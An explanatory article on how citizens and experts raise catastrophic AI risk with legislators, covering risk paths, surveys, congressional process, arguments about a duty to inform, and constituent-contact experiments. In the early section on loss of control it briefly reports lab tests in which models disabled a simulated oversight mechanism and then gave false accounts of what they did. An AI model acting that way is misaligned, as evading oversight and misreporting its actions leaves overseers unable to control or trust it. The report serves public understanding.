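# How Citizens and Experts Raise Catastrophic AI Risks with Elected Representatives

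## What legislators are told about AI risk, and how a warning reaches them

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. Since 2023, scientists, company executives, campaign groups and private citizens have raised it with legislators, from members of the US Senate and the House of Lords to those of state assemblies. Some write to their own representatives. Others hold private briefings, testify to committees, leave AI companies and speak out, hire lobbyists, march, or pay for advertisements and election campaigns. Their opponents include companies with profits at stake, politicians who call the danger a hoax, and researchers who think talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that people already suffer.

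### What advocates say could go wrong

Advocates describe two main paths to catastrophe. One is misuse, in which people use AI to do deliberate harm, for instance to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Nominees of more than 30 countries advised on the report, and it contains no policy recommendations, which makes it easy to give to a legislator of any party.

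The other path is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. According to Bengio and colleagues, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a position from which it can do damage, such as access to cloud computing or permission to move money. The evidence so far comes largely from laboratories. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of late 2025, the latest their evidence covers, could not yet cause loss of control, partly because AI agents lost track of long tasks. But the length of task that agents could manage had been doubling about every seven months, so a legislator who reads that judgement a year later should not rely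 on it.

Extinction is the most extreme outcome of both paths. Arguments that AI could lead to extinction mostly concern superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Some find extinction plausible, while others argue that AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the danger in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. More evidence has not settled the dispute. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a November report, still describes the likelihood and triggers of catastrophic risk as uncertain.

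AI Impacts asked AI researchers about outcomes like human extinction in four different wordings, according to the *FAQ* on its survey method, and in 2023 the median answer was a 5% chance, or 10% on one wording. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only about 3% of respondents named existential risk and another 4% named the alignment and control of AI systems, while malicious use led the list with 11%. The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation. A legislator who hears only the 5% from a campaigner, or only the 3% from a sceptic, gets the wrong picture. Both surveys predate 2026.

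Some critics object to the whole line of inquiry, saying in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that preoccupation with speculative futures draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights today. Legislators have little time, so this argument about how they should spend it has some force.

Legislators face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A law passed early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to the risks. Much of the argument in legislatures is about which mistake would be worse.

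### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

In May 2023, the US nonprofit Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, which states in one sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Senior Chinese researchers and a sitting member of Congress, the California Democrat Ted Lieu, also signed.

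The organisers wanted the statement to make it easier to voice worries about the most severe risks, and to create common knowledge that serious people held them. This is why advocates approaching legislators have relied on it ever since. A constituent with no credentials can put it at the top of an email, and a staffer (an employee of a legislator or committee) can check the names in a minute. The fear is also hard to dismiss as an outsider's misunderstanding when the people building the technology have signed the statement.

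The Statement gives no probability, date or policy, so a legislator can agree with all of it and still have no action to take. Later approaches usually add an "ask", the specific thing the advocate wants the legislator to do, such as sponsor a bill. Lieu's case gives some idea of the pace of legislation. By September 2026 he held a leadership post among House Democrats and was urging colleagues to back a bill requiring a "kill switch" in powerful models. The bill had a Republican co-sponsor but had not received a floor vote.

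### From an inbox to a bill

A legislator will probably never read a constituent's email about losing control of AI. A staffer, often a junior one, logs the topic and the writer's position and sends a reply that the office may have drafted months earlier. The legislator receives a tally of the emails. A member of the US House may employ up to 18 permanent staff, divided between Washington and the district, and the one who handles AI usually handles several other subjects too. British MPs have smaller teams, and many members of the House of Lords have no paid staff.

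An expert who gets a meeting usually meets a staffer, who decides how much to pass on to the member. If the member is persuaded, the easiest next step is to ask a question. At Westminster, an MP can put a written question to a minister or forward a constituent's letter to the department, and Canadian MPs have similar options. A US member can write to an agency or a company, or raise the matter when officials appear before a committee. Someone in government then has to look up the subject and commit to an answer, though no law changes as a result.

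Changing the law takes a bill or an amendment. In Congress, each bill goes to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject. The chair decides whether to hold a hearing, where witnesses testify, or a markup, where members amend the text and vote on sending it forward. Most bills never get past this stage. A legislator outside the committee has little influence over it, so an expert can fully convince that legislator and still fail to advance a bill. AI complicates the process because several committees can claim jurisdiction over part of it. The bills before Congress in September 2026 variously gave the main role to the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security.

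In the US Congress, party leaders control the calendar, chiefly the Speaker in the House and the majority leader in the Senate. In Britain and Canada, government business fills most of the timetable, and a backbencher's own bill seldom becomes law if ministers oppose it. Advocates there mostly need to persuade a minister, which they can try to do through MPs and committees.

The warnings from inside AI companies in September 2026 show that a message can move quickly through most of this system and then stop. Lawmakers voiced concern within days, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). They had dozens of bills to regulate or promote the industry, Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed leaders for a vote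 on theirs, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

The leaders did not schedule one. Speaker Mike Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could regulate themselves. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no measure ready for a vote, and several senators told Roll Call that their party's policy lunch that week had not discussed AI regulation in depth. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats called on Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed safeguards, but a minority party can do little more than ask. By late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that only a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs seemed plausible before the elections.

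Legislators can also pass a warning on to their party's leaders. On 19 November 2026 Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader that experts saw a growing near-term risk of a catastrophic incident, and that the winner should have a plan for regulation on day one. The next day Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) described Senate Democrats debating how to set up guardrails quickly. By 23 November one candidate, Chris Van Hollen, had published a reply that included mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). It probably helped that Hickenlooper had a vote in the leadership contest. The letter also shows how a warning changes as it is passed on, because it raises catastrophic risk alongside entry-level jobs, household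 energy bills and farmers' water.

Ministers and agencies can skip most of these steps. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House AI task force has given frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models, until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. This did not require a statute. A legislator's letter to an agency may therefore have more effect than one would expect, although a later administration can reverse this one's orders.

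### The main routes

| Route | Who can use it | What it costs | What it can yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constituent contact | Anyone the legislator represents | Minutes for an email or call, hours for a visit | A logged opinion, a reply, sometimes a meeting or a letter to a minister |
| Briefing (a private meeting to inform) | Experts, advocacy groups, well-prepared constituents | Days of preparation, travel, many unanswered requests | An informed staffer; a signature, a question or a sponsor |
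| Testimony (evidence to a committee) | Invited witnesses; in Britain and Canada, often anyone who submits in writing | Preparation, and hostile questions on the record | A public record that reports and bills can draw on |
| Insider disclosure | Current and former staff of AI companies | Possibly a job, a career or a lawsuit | Facts that outsiders cannot get; press attention; a hearing |
| Lobbying | Companies, trade bodies and groups that can pay for it | Salaries or fees, and registration where the law requires it | Changes to a bill's wording; early notice of what is moving |
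| Public campaign | Anyone who can organise or pay for one | From volunteers' weekends to large advertising budgets | Salience: the issue weighs more with voters and legislators |
| Election spending | Donors and political committees, within national limits | From small donations to many millions of dollars | Candidates' attention; a friendlier or more hostile legislature |

Lobbying ordinarily means any contact intended to influence legislation or official decisions. Each country's law defines it more narrowly, so much of what the table describes never appears in a lobbying register. Limits on election money differ even more between countries. Britain and Canada cap what outside groups may spend on a campaign, while a US super PAC may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it does not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

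### Information and pressure

A legislator who does nothing about a warning may not understand it, or may understand it but see no reason to give it time or risk votes over it. Information addresses the first problem, while pressure addresses the second by changing what the legislator stands to gain or lose. Explaining to a staffer how a model behaved in a safety test provides information. Sending the same office 300 emails mostly applies pressure, because the repeated emails contain nothing new about AI, though the office does learn something about its voters from them.

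People who know this field disagree about whether legislators mainly lack information or pressure from voters. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts extinction from superintelligence, argues that the main obstacle is getting people to understand the threat. The page lists many politicians from both US parties who had begun to speak about it, including one who feared that the race to be first in AI might be a race to lose control. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and a veteran political operative, takes nearly the opposite view in Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*. He says politicians claim to lead but usually "follow where the voters are", and move very quickly once they see voters move.

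The events of September fit Lehane's view better, though not completely. Congress had heard the warnings, and the only measure with a chance of passing concerned electricity bills, which voters were already angry about. But the information itself had failed to persuade the two people best placed to block a law. Johnson thought the warnings were overstated, and President Donald Trump called the issue a "hoax".

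Information and pressure each fail when used alone. Legislators can easily accept information and then ignore it, and people can easily offer it insincerely. Axios points out that AI companies can make sweeping proposals they know won't be adopted and still claim to have warned Washington. Pressure without information can win a vote for whatever bill is at hand, whether or not it would reduce the risk.

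### Congress in December 2026

Alarm about AI is now widespread in the US Congress, but there is still no comprehensive federal law on catastrophic AI risk. In September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate but that progress might be slow. On 4 December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had passed. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control on 3 January 2027, which will give them the power to subpoena, as *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) notes. Their members plan many AI bills, according to *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. But Trump has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of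 both chambers. Hearings will therefore probably come well before any law, unless Democrats can attach AI provisions to one of the bills that Congress must pass each year. AI will also have to compete for floor time with healthcare and ending the Iran war, which ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026) puts at the front of the new House majority's agenda.

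## Whether citizens and experts have a duty to inform their representatives

People who contact legislators about catastrophic AI risk often say they have a duty to do it. De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, which wants an international treaty to pause AI development, told fellow protesters that they had "a moral duty to ourselves and our descendants" in *A future worth fighting for*, a speech at the US Capitol in April 2026. A blogger called awestover was less sure before meeting a Massachusetts senator. The meeting felt like part of a civic duty, "or at least it feels nice and virtuous and low effort", but the blogger thought there was a pretty weak case that it would achieve anything.

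The argument for a duty runs roughly like this:

1. Representatives can act only on what they know.
2. Many representatives know little about catastrophic AI risk.
3. Telling them costs little.
4. The stakes are very large.
5. So people who know about the risk ought to tell their representatives.

Saying that people ought to inform their legislators could mean that they may do so, that they deserve praise if they do, or that they do wrong if they don't. Almost nobody disputes that they may. Edmund Burke, in *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, told the voters who had just sent him to Parliament in 1774 that he would not take orders from them, yet he called delivering an opinion "the right of all men". Whether people deserve praise depends on how honestly and how well they inform their legislators. It is harder to decide whether they do wrong by staying silent.

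### How well the premises hold

Representatives have to know about a risk before they can act on it, but they may know and still not act, as Congress did in September 2026. Writing a good law still requires knowledge, because someone has to choose provisions that reduce the risk.

The claim that legislators know little about these risks comes mostly from people who campaign on the issue. ControlAI's *How You Can Help* says that most politicians do not know that AI poses an extinction risk. ControlAI is a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence and has briefed more than 300 lawmakers in four countries. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026), who devised the group's strategy, argues that policy organisations act as if policymakers needed persuading, when most have not heard of the problem at all. *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers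 on the threat*, a ControlAI staff member's account of meetings in Britain, reports that parliamentarians were surprised to learn that no engineer programs a model to deceive users or resist shutdown. These are impressions from people whose work assumes that legislators are ignorant, though the detail about programming is specific enough to be credible. The claim is also less accurate than it was, since few members of the US Congress can now be unaware of the warnings, although many may not understand them. It probably holds better in state and devolved legislatures.

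ControlAI estimates that its online tools let someone contact a legislator in one to three minutes, but this counts only the time to send the message. A person who has not studied the subject needs hours to check whether the message is true. Reading it also takes up staff time, and a British legislator's office often has two to five staff. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the volume of correspondence that parliamentarians receive as "overwhelming". Experts sacrifice more, because they spend days preparing and sometimes damage their reputations, and some insiders gave up pay to speak.

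The stakes are very large if the warnings are even roughly right. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. But such large stakes can make almost any probability seem high enough to create a duty to inform representatives. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes a scenario of extinction or subjugation that "dwarfs the significance of all other problems", and connects it to how funders allocate their money. Legislators also hear from people who fear pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and cannot let each danger override the others.

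Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow without a moral principle. One candidate is what the philosopher Julia Maskivker calls a duty of easy aid, which is a duty to help others when you can do so with very little sacrifice. She uses it to argue that well-informed citizens should vote, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (2016). The duty covers an email from someone who already understands the subject, but not weeks of study or a trip to the capital.

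The same entry describes an objection called the particularity problem. Even if citizens should support some goal, such as justice or the welfare of others, it does not follow that they must support it in one particular way, since they could instead volunteer, donate, protest or do useful work. Maskivker replies, in effect, that people can do both, which is persuasive when the task takes ten minutes but weak when it is a demanding campaign.

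### What citizens owe

How much a legislator needs to hear from citizens depends on the representative's role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Political Representation* contrasts delegates, who follow their constituents' expressed preferences, with trustees, who follow their own judgement. A delegate cannot do the job if constituents stay silent. Burke, a trustee, thought a member of Parliament owed voters his judgement but should also seriously consider their opinions.

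Delegates and trustees call for different messages. In *I asked my senator to slow AI*, a citizen describes being content with an inelegant phone call because "I just have to convince him that I care". That is enough for a delegate, but a trustee could fairly reply that a citizen's concern is not evidence of the risk.

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin thought it a mistake to settle this conflict in favour of either side. In her view, representatives must be free to decide, and citizens must be able to judge them, partly by the reasons they give when they go against their constituents' wishes. This suggests that a citizen should ask for a reasoned reply as well as stating a view. A student's column in The Progressive in April 2026 proposed a suitable question: what is your plan for an AI catastrophe?

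Jane Mansbridge, another theorist, distinguishes four ways in which legislators represent people, and each affects what a message can do:

- In promissory representation, voters judge legislators by their campaign promises, so the best time to raise AI is before an election.
- In anticipatory representation, legislators do what they expect voters to reward next time. Messages help them form that expectation.
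- In gyroscopic representation, legislators follow their own principles and experience. A letter will probably change little, and it matters more who holds the seat.
- In surrogate representation, a legislator speaks for people who live elsewhere. This offers something to a citizen whose own member sends only automated replies, as one reader of the ControlAI account complained.

These theories explain why a legislature works badly if nobody informs it, but they do not show that every citizen must do so. The philosophers Loren Lomasky and Geoffrey Brennan make a similar point about voting with a parody about farming. We would all starve if nobody farmed, but it does not follow that everyone should, because we only need enough people to do it. Someone who stays silent while others write is also not free riding in the same way as a person who enjoys police protection without paying tax, because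 one good briefing may give an office all the facts it needs.

Another argument is that citizens who do nothing about an injustice are complicit in it. Representatives act in their citizens' names, so on Eric Beerbohm's view citizens are partial authors of the law and share responsibility for injustices they do nothing to resist. If it is unjust to let companies endanger the public, citizens who stay silent seem to share the blame. But a citizen could also resist by protesting, donating or writing to a newspaper, so the argument supports a duty to do something, not a specific duty to write to a legislator.

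Jason Brennan (2009), in *Polluting the Polls*, holds that citizens have no duty to vote, but that those who do vote must vote well. Brennan lists "writing senators" among the optional ways to contribute to society, alongside going to work. Brennan accepts that one bad vote does almost no harm. In one example, the worse candidate would cost the economy $33 billion, yet the expected harm of a single vote for that candidate is a fraction of a dollar with more than 2,600 zeros after the decimal point. Bad votes do harm collectively, as car exhaust does, and Brennan thinks it unfair to add to such a harm when refraining is little burden. Arvan, in *People Do Not Have a Duty to Avoid Voting Badly*, rejects this duty.

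If Brennan is right about votes, a similar argument seems to apply to letters. Hundreds of emails that present a disputed probability as settled fact can mislead an office, even though no single email would. The wrong is smaller because a staffer can check a letter and ignore it, while a ballot counts no matter how badly the voter reasoned. But an office that only tallies topics and positions doesn't check the letters' claims.

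Citizens do not need to master machine learning to avoid wronging others. Brennan discusses a division of labour, proposed by the political philosopher Thomas Christiano, in which citizens choose the aims of government and experts work out the means. A citizen can competently say that no company should be free to risk human extinction for faster progress, but asking for a particular licensing system or treaty takes much more knowledge. A citizen who sticks to aims, and admits to relying on experts for the facts, probably wrongs nobody.

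Someone who understands the risk and can write to their representative in a few minutes has a weak duty to do so, though they could reasonably do other useful civic work instead. This duty doesn't require people who know nothing about AI to study it so that they can write.

### What experts owe

An engineer who notices a crack in a bridge should tell whoever can close the bridge. The engineer knows something that others don't, the danger is serious, a warning could help, and the burden of giving it is far smaller than the harm of a collapse. An AI researcher who has watched a model evade its safeguards is in much the same position. A researcher in an unrelated part of computer science, who has read the same public statements as everyone else, is closer to an informed citizen.

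People who helped build the technology have a further reason to speak. Many of them think someone else would do the same work if they left. Jason Brennan tests this kind of excuse by imagining a hundred shooters who are about to kill a child and invite you to fire as well. Each bullet would be fatal, so the child will die whatever you do, but most people think it would be wrong to join in. If the work is dangerous, this case is an argument for refusing to take part in it, though it does not by itself require anyone to contact a legislator. But people who have exposed the public to a risk without asking plausibly owe the public an explanation, and elected representatives are obvious people to give it to.

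Experts have several reasons to hold back from briefing lawmakers. *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* reports that technical researchers have said their training makes them ill-suited to the task, but replies that ControlAI colleagues with that background do it well. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) repeats a suggestion that climate scientists understate their risk estimates for fear of seeming alarmist, and urges attention to whether AI researchers feel able to speak honestly. It also mentions information hazards, which are facts too dangerous to spread widely. These give experts a good reason to leave some details out of a briefing.

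Some campaigners think caution has turned into evasion. Alfour accuses many think tanks of almost never mentioning extinction plainly to policymakers. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that people who act as if their belief in the danger were shameful invite others to treat it that way. This is advice about persuasion, but it also has a moral side. An expert who privately fears extinction but tells a legislator only about deepfakes gives the legislator a false idea of what experts think. Doing so in response to a direct question would be wrong even if the expert had no duty to volunteer anything.

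Experts who have a duty to warn must still decide whether to recommend a policy. Roger Pielke (2007), in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, describes several roles that scientists can choose between. A pure scientist stays out of policy, and a science arbiter answers factual questions. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to one preferred outcome. An honest broker sets out or widens the range of options and leaves the choice to the decision-maker. Pielke calls advocacy a "noble role" in a democracy and criticizes only stealth advocates, who present their policy preferences as scientific findings. Adler, in a review of Pielke's book, writes that stealth advocacy weakens public confidence in scientific objectivity.

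An AI expert who reports test results is acting as an arbiter, but becomes an advocate when asking for a ban on superintelligence, because that request depends on a judgment about how much economic growth or military advantage to give up for safety. Advocacy is acceptable if the expert admits to it.

Pielke adds that an expert's right role depends on the situation. When a tornado is coming, everyone wants to survive, and an expert should tell people where to shelter. A national abortion policy depends on values that people do not share, so scientists cannot settle it. Catastrophic AI risk resembles the tornado in that almost nobody wants extinction, but experts disagree about whether such a catastrophe is coming, and the precautions could be expensive. The honest broker therefore seems the better model for most briefings, at least until the evidence is clearer.

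That role is hard for a single expert. Pielke thinks committees do it best, since each person brings biases and nobody knows everything relevant. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, doubts that a lone scientist can achieve much with so many voices now competing for attention. Legislators also may not want a neutral list of options. One British parliamentarian interrupted a ControlAI briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" An expert can answer with several options and say which one they would choose.

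Breakthrough Institute's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?* asks whether scientists who fear for society are morally obliged to promote policies. Most AI experts probably have no such obligation, because knowing how a model behaves does not make someone a good judge of legislation. Their duty is therefore to warn representatives and share the evidence behind the warning, and they can choose whether to promote policies.

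### Objections to a duty

Some critics think the evidence is too uncertain for anyone to have a duty to pass it on. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* draws on Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting to argue that experts consistently overestimate risks from their own field, and that forecasts more than ten years ahead are almost useless for policy. It also repeats the point that the base rate for human extinction is zero. That is weak evidence, because nobody could be alive to record a different rate. Experts' tendency to overestimate risks is a more serious problem. *ARCHES* raises the opposite concern, understatement, and it is not clear which tendency is stronger among AI researchers.

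Experts who are unsure about a risk can tell their representatives so. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that early studies of global warming and the ozone hole predicted damage before anyone detected it, so a government that waits for observed harm will sometimes act too late. It recommends process regulations, which help governments identify and study risks, as a foundation for later decisions. A legislator can support these regulations without believing any particular forecast.

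False alarms are a danger even when they are sincere. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) warns that people who know little about AI tend to raise alarms first, which could make it harder for policymakers to raise the same concerns later, when they are accurate. The paper is about claims that AI systems are sentient, but legislators could tire of extinction warnings in the same way. This is a reason to avoid careless predictions, especially ones with dates. It is also a reason for well-informed people to speak early, before others have set the terms of the debate. If someone warns of a 5% risk and the event does not happen, a legislator may remember the warning as a false alarm even if the estimate was sound.

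Another objection is that experts would gain more than an equal say. Every citizen has one vote, but an AI scientist who gets an hour with a senator has far more influence than a constituent whose email goes into a tally. Even Brennan, who thinks many people should not vote, rejects giving extra votes to the educated. Advice differs from a vote because the senator can ignore it. But the objection has force when the meeting is private and the expert's employer stands to gain. Experts can reduce the problem by disclosing who pays them, putting evidence on the public record where possible, and telling legislators who disagrees with them.

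Legislators also have their own duty to learn about AI risk. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, and it is hard to see how a state could meet such an obligation if its legislators ignored the subject. Citizens and experts should still speak up when legislators neglect this duty, just as a drowning swimmer's friends should shout if the lifeguard is looking the other way. But because legislators have this duty, a committee chair who never asks about the risk is more to blame than a citizen who never writes about it.

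### Whether one message is worth the time

The most common doubt is that one message makes no difference, so people should spend their time on something else. Philosophers have studied the same problem in voting. The expected value of a vote is p × (value of the better candidate − value of the worse one) − C, where p is the chance that the vote decides the election and C is the value of what the voter gives up to cast it. Estimates of p vary widely. In some models, p is near zero whenever one candidate leads. In another, it is about 1 in 10 million in US states where the race is very close. The philosopher Zach Barnett argues that it is at least 1 divided by the number of voters.

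The philosopher Christopher Freiman concludes that most political action is an ineffective way to help people, and that we should donate to charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation. The comparison can be applied to a meeting with a legislator, under these assumptions:

- A citizen spends four hours on the meeting, and could otherwise have earned $25 an hour and given the $100 to charity.
- The charity saves one life per $5,000, so $100 saves 0.02 lives on average.
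- A particular AI law would lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points.
- Extinction would kill the roughly 8 billion people now alive, so the law would save 8 million lives in expectation.

If p is the chance that the meeting decides whether the law passes, the meeting saves 8 million × p lives in expectation.

| Chance that the meeting decides the outcome | Expected lives saved | Compared with donating $100 |
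|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.8 | 40 times better |
| 1 in 400 million | 0.02 | Equal |
| 1 in 4 billion | 0.002 | 10 times worse |

The conclusion changes at p = 1 in 400 million, and nobody knows whether p for a typical meeting is above or below that. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026) reports that 125 British parliamentarians signed the group's statement within sixteen months, and that two House of Lords debates and a proposed amendment to a government bill followed. A critic replying to Alfour's post objected that signatures and briefings do not show that the approach works, and asked for examples of legislators who had made AI takeover a core issue. Neither the paper's results nor the critic's objection gives a value for p.

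The other assumptions also matter. If the catastrophe would kill a million people instead of everyone, the meeting would need a 1 in 50,000 chance of deciding the outcome to match the donation. In the other direction, *The current bottleneck is political will* cites a tentative estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the chance of AI takeover would fall from about 45% to about 7% if a strong, enforced international agreement replaced today's modest efforts. If that estimate is right, political change could reduce the risk by far more than 0.1 percentage points, although no single law would achieve the full reduction.

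The calculation also assumes that the law helps. A citizen who is just as likely to promote an equally harmful law does no good in expectation, and a higher chance of influence would raise the expected benefit and the expected harm by the same amount. This is the best reason to take Brennan's demand for competence seriously.

The favourable row of the table gives someone with spare time and sound information a good reason to meet their representative, but even that row doesn't show that silence is wrong. If a 40-fold advantage created a strict duty, citizens would have to keep meeting their representatives until they had no free time left or further meetings stopped helping, and few people accept a duty that demanding.

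### Speaking for people who have no vote

De Simone's appeal to descendants extends the argument to people who are not yet alive. They cannot vote, write or attend a hearing, and if humanity becomes extinct they will never exist. *Existential Advocacy*, John Bliss's 2024 study based on 53 interviews and fieldwork with a legal research group, describes lawyers struggling with what it means to act for them. Some saw themselves as continuing the civil rights tradition of giving a voice to people without one. Others denied that they could "represent" future people at all, reasoning that representatives need to hear from the people they represent.

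To deal with not knowing what future people will want, the lawyers mainly proposed protecting basic needs, such as survival, that almost anyone would want met, and keeping options open so that later generations can choose for themselves. Preventing extinction does both. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that people today cannot give future people real political power but can act as their trustees. Like Burke's trusteeship, this depends on judgement, but future people cannot vote out a trustee who judges badly.

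Advocates can easily attribute their own opinions to future generations, because no future person can contradict a claim like "Future generations need this bill." Some of Bliss's interviewees worried about this and tried to stay accountable to living people as a check. For instance, they would ask whether $5,000 spent on an event about the future could have saved a child's life now. MacAskill and Tyler John propose citizens' panels with an explicit mandate to consider future interests, so that self-appointed advocates are not the only ones speaking for future generations.

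Large estimates of the future population also distort the arithmetic. Bliss mentions a potential 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. With that figure in the example above, a meeting is better than the donation if it has even a 1 in 500 trillion chance of success, so almost any meeting about any extinction risk would be better than donating. Most of Bliss's interviewees were uncertain or sceptical about making the far future the top priority. Some reported that diplomats from the Global South resisted proposals about existential risk, partly because these seemed to divert attention from problems their own people already had.

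Advocates can avoid most of these difficulties by starting with people already alive. Today's children have no vote either, and a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill them along with everyone else.

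## Writing, calling and visiting as a constituent

Anyone can raise catastrophic AI risk with their own representatives, without credentials or money. Two randomised experiments suggest that a few messages can change votes on minor state bills. Evidence that such messages change what national legislators do about AI is much weaker.

### What an office does with a message

Many congressional offices use contact details to screen out people who are not constituents. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* (2021), based on interviews with 18 senior congressional staffers and a survey of 101, reports that staff log the remaining messages in a database and search it before a vote or speech to see how many people wrote and what they wanted.

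According to *How Congressional Offices Process Constituent Communication*, an average House office received an estimated 65,000 emails in 2020. Between two-thirds and nine-tenths of messages are form emails, which a campaign writes and a supporter only signs. About two-thirds of offices compile a weekly mail report, but only half share their reports with the member. Roughly half of offices list just the top issues, often three or five, and a quarter include some of the constituents' own words. An email about losing control of AI is therefore more likely to reach the legislator if it is striking enough to quote.

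Unfamiliar subjects get more senior attention. If a congressional office has no reply on file, the legislative director and chief of staff often help write one, and in 42% of offices the member is involved in approving it. Most offices presumably have a stock reply about AI by now, but a precise question, such as who should audit AI developers, may still require a new one.

British MPs also check writers' addresses and, by convention, leave people from other constituencies to their own MPs. Members of the House of Lords don't represent constituencies, so anyone may write to them, but they don't depend on the writer's vote.

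### Making the request

A US resident has a House member, two senators and one or more state legislators. The Center for AI Safety's *Take Action on AI* page looks up both federal and state legislators. People in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have devolved representatives as well as an MP. It is usually best to approach a representative who can act soon, such as a member of the committee that has the relevant bill.

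| Way of making contact | Time needed | What usually happens |
|---|---|---|
| Form email | 1 to 3 minutes | Staff group it with identical messages and often discount it |
| Personal letter or email | Perhaps 20 minutes | Staff log it, and may quote it in a mail report |
| Phone call | A minute or two | A junior staffer notes the topic and the caller's side |
| Town hall | An evening | The legislator hears the question, and staff may record it |
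| Office visit | 15 to 30 minutes, plus preparation and travel | A staffer listens, asks questions and may report to the member |

Whether they write, call or visit, constituents should make one request that the office can accept or refuse. ControlAI's *Write to your representative* provides a template for asking the recipient to call publicly for new laws and help form a coalition aimed at banning superintelligence. That is reasonable for a first email, but the template names no bill, and an office can answer it with general sympathy. A request to co-sponsor a specific bill is harder to evade.

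In the rest of the message, the writer should say where they live, why the subject matters to them and what evidence they rely on. The Dreier Roundtable cites research suggesting that constituents are more likely to succeed if they quote a think tank the legislator already favours. So a Republican office might give more weight to a conservative institute's paper on AI than to a campaign group's leaflet.

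Visitors should ask for a meeting two to four weeks ahead, bring a one-page summary and expect to see a staffer. Few offices commit themselves during the meeting, so much of the work comes afterwards. One local organiser for PauseAI US has described pestering his representative's office for weeks until it gave its support. Staying in touch may also help later. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* finds that when an office has heard little about a bill, its staff seek out opinions, mostly from organised groups but also from the small set of constituents who regularly attend public meetings.

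### Experiments on votes

Legislators may hear most from people who already agree with them, so comparing legislators who receive many messages with those who receive few can mislead. Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, avoided this problem by randomly choosing which legislators would hear from constituents.

Bergan published the first experiment, on emails to New Hampshire legislators, in 2009. *Writing Your Representatives*, a cost-effectiveness analysis, reports that legislators in the contacted group received about three emails each, and that support for the bill was 20 percentage points higher among them than among the others. Three emails is more than it sounds, because a New Hampshire representative has only about 3,000 constituents. The emails were probably form letters, though Bergan does not specify.

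*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2014) reports the second experiment, run with a health group that was campaigning in 2011 for a law requiring Michigan schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. Bergan and Cole grouped legislators by chamber, party, past votes and other traits, then randomly assigned them to receive either no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. A consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill and asked if they would tell their legislator to support it. It connected those who agreed directly to the legislator's office. The calls were spread evenly over two weeks.

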